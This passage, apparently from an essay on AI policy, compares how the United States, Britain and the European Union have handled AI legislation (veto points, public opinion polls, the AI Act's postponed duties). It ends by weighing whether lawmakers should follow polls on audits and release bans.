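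On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the two candidates for Senate majority leader to consider a select committee on AI. Hickenlooper (2026) wrote that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and that the panel would complement existing committees. One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, preferred a joint committee of both chambers. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. Sanders, who is also expected to chair a committee, did not immediately endorse the idea. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

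There is similar resistance in the House. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a panel. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer over Van Hollen on 1 December, and Schumer had not taken a position on the panel.

A select panel would speed up legislation only if it could send bills to the floor, and most select panels can only investigate and recommend. Van Hollen said that his version would not take over other committees' legislative work, so it would have added a forum without removing a veto point. In 2002 the House gave a select committee more power, letting it combine standing committees' recommendations into the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security. An AI panel with that power could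 merge overlapping bills, but committee chairs would have to give up some control.

Van Hollen also supported a change to Senate rules proposed by Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican. Certain bipartisan bills that had passed committee would get quicker floor consideration but need a two-thirds majority to pass. This would help widely supported bills that leaders had neglected, but not a bill with only 60 supporters. Any bill that passed this way would already have the Senate votes to override a veto.

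#### What a majority can do alone

Congressional investigations don't need 60 Senate votes or the president's signature. From 3 January, Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' statements about what they intend to examine, including how advanced Nvidia chips reached China. Hearings can uncover facts and draw attention to an issue, but they cannot require a company to test its models.

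Schumer's last term as majority leader shows how discussion can take the place of legislation. In 2023 he held nine closed forums on AI with executives, researchers and others. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, note that bills on deceptive election content, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed during that term despite bipartisan support. They think open hearings would have helped the public understand the need to act. That is plausible, but Republicans controlled the House at the time, and Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

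### Britain: few veto points and no bill

Britain is a good test of the institutional explanation because a government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any law it wants. The House of Lords can usually delay a bill by only about a year, and by convention it does not defeat measures promised in the governing party's manifesto. Britain has no presidential veto, and its courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament.

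Public support for AI regulation is high. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that argues for stronger AI rules, surveyed 1,928 British adults in late 2025. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, reports that 89 percent called independent regulation of AI important, and only 1 percent called it not at all important. Mandatory safety testing had 82 percent support. Thirty-eight percent agreed that keeping up with other countries on AI was important even if that meant lighter rules. The institute's stake in the subject and the agree-or-disagree format of some questions may have raised the figures, but probably not enough to explain majorities this large.

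Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The party won 411 of the 650 seats in the Commons that July. By December 2025 it had proposed no AI bill, and Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that there would be no "big all-encompassing bill". The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one.

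AI legislation stalled in Britain because ministers stopped wanting it, not because anyone else had the power to block it. Ministers control most of the Commons timetable, and bills from other members rarely pass without their support. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has introduced an AI regulation bill twice without success. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said in January 2025 that Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it", and the Guardian reported the next month that ministers had delayed their bill partly to align with the Trump administration. Concerns about investment and foreign competition can therefore stop a popular measure even where Parliament could easily pass it.

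### The European Union: many veto points and a law

A bill faces at least as many obstacles in the European Union as in Washington. Only the European Commission can formally propose most laws, and both the European Parliament and the Council must then approve them. Council approval usually requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 national governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The EU nevertheless enacted the broadest AI law of the three. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the Parliament passed it by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and it came into force that August.

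The Act bans some uses of AI and puts strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and credit. It also regulates general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful. The bill nearly lost some of its rules for general-purpose models in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy, which together have almost half the EU's population, asked for self-regulation instead. With one more government they could have blocked the text, but they eventually accepted it.

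*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyses a telephone survey of 1,506 people commissioned by Germany's government in June 2023. About 90 percent wanted legal requirements for AI, but only 23 percent had heard of the EU's regulation. Asked about it, 49 percent called it appropriate, 32 percent not strict enough and 11 percent too strict. Even among those who thought it too strict, 73 percent wanted some legal requirements. The survey covers one country and predates the final text, but it suggests that a strict law can pass without much public attention.

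The EU later postponed part of the Act. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify digital rules, and the change came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Duties for most high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Starting in December 2026, the amendment also bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images.

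The Act had taken more than three years to pass, but the delay took eight months, even though the same institutions had to approve it. One reason was the approaching deadline. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready, so rejecting the delay would have meant applying the rules without them. Veto points favour inaction, but a deadline can make inaction the worse choice for nearly everyone.

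The table compares the three cases. The poll questions differ, so the percentages do not show which public wants regulation most.

| | Public opinion | Who must agree to a law | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80 percent would keep safety and data rules even if AI developed more slowly (2025) | House, usually 60 senators, president | No general federal statute |
| Britain | 89 percent call independent regulation important (late 2025) | In practice, a government with a Commons majority | No frontier AI bill by September 2026 |
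| European Union | About 90 percent want legal requirements (Germany, June 2023) | Commission, Parliament, at least 15 governments | AI Act since August 2024; high-risk duties postponed in 2026 |

The three cases suggest, though they cannot prove, that the number of veto points matters less than whether those who control the agenda want a law. If veto points were decisive, Britain should have passed a law first. The European Commission had promised an AI law. Without it, companies could have faced 27 sets of national rules, so many had a reason to prefer a single European law. Most of the largest AI developers were American, so fewer European companies had a lot to lose. American companies that complain about conflicting state laws have a similar reason to accept a federal one, and the FRONTIER Act offers them that bargain.

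American state legislatures are a closer comparison with Congress, because they have the same parties and deal with the same companies. They generally don't need a 60 percent vote to pass ordinary bills. California and New York enacted frontier AI laws in 2025 while Congress enacted none, so the extra federal hurdles probably matter. But governors in both states kept release bans out of the law, and state policy in general matches majority opinion only about half the time.

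### Should the law follow the polls?

Slow legislation may also be desirable. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him to Parliament, that a representative owed them his judgement as well as his effort, and would betray them if he sacrificed that judgement to their opinion. James Madison similarly defended the US Senate as a check on the public's temporary mistakes. On this view, a legislator who studies a popular AI bill and then votes against it is doing the job properly.

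AI legislation gives this argument some support. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, because ChatGPT did not yet exist. Lawmakers added them during negotiations that supporters of quick action might have called too slow. Colorado replaced its first AI law before it took effect. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained that when a technology is new, governments can still change its course but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and users depend on it, and change is expensive.

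Polls on AI rules also haven't stated a cost for voters to weigh, and the 2016 votes on background checks show how far support can fall when opponents campaign. A legislator who expects support for an AI bill to fall in the same way might reasonably discount a poll taken before any campaign.

But Burke's defence applies to representatives who make a decision, and Congress has mostly avoided making one. Hawley and Blumenthal had to press leaders even for a vote on their bill, and Britain's government gave up a manifesto promise without asking the Commons to debate a bill. Elected representatives may overrule the public, but voters can judge that choice only if there is a vote or a bill.

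Collingridge's dilemma is also an argument against waiting, since change gets harder with time. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, said that as models become more powerful "it's harder to conduct oversight of them", according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. The risk of early mistakes is a better reason to make laws easy to revise, with review dates or an agency that can update technical requirements, than to have no law. This is particularly true of audits and incident reports, which would give legislators the evidence they say they lack.

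The objection that voters ignore costs is strongest for polls that describe only benefits. It is weaker for government testing of AI that makes critical decisions, because most people still favoured testing after reading the opposing arguments that the Program for Public Consultation presented. Legislators don't have a reliable estimate of the cost either.

How much weight a legislator should give the polls therefore depends on the proposal. A release ban could cost companies a great deal if regulators judged a model wrongly, and public support for such bills is fairly shallow, so moving slowly is reasonable. Audits cost less and are easier to reverse, and public support for them is firmer, so delay is much harder to defend, especially when the bill never reached a vote.
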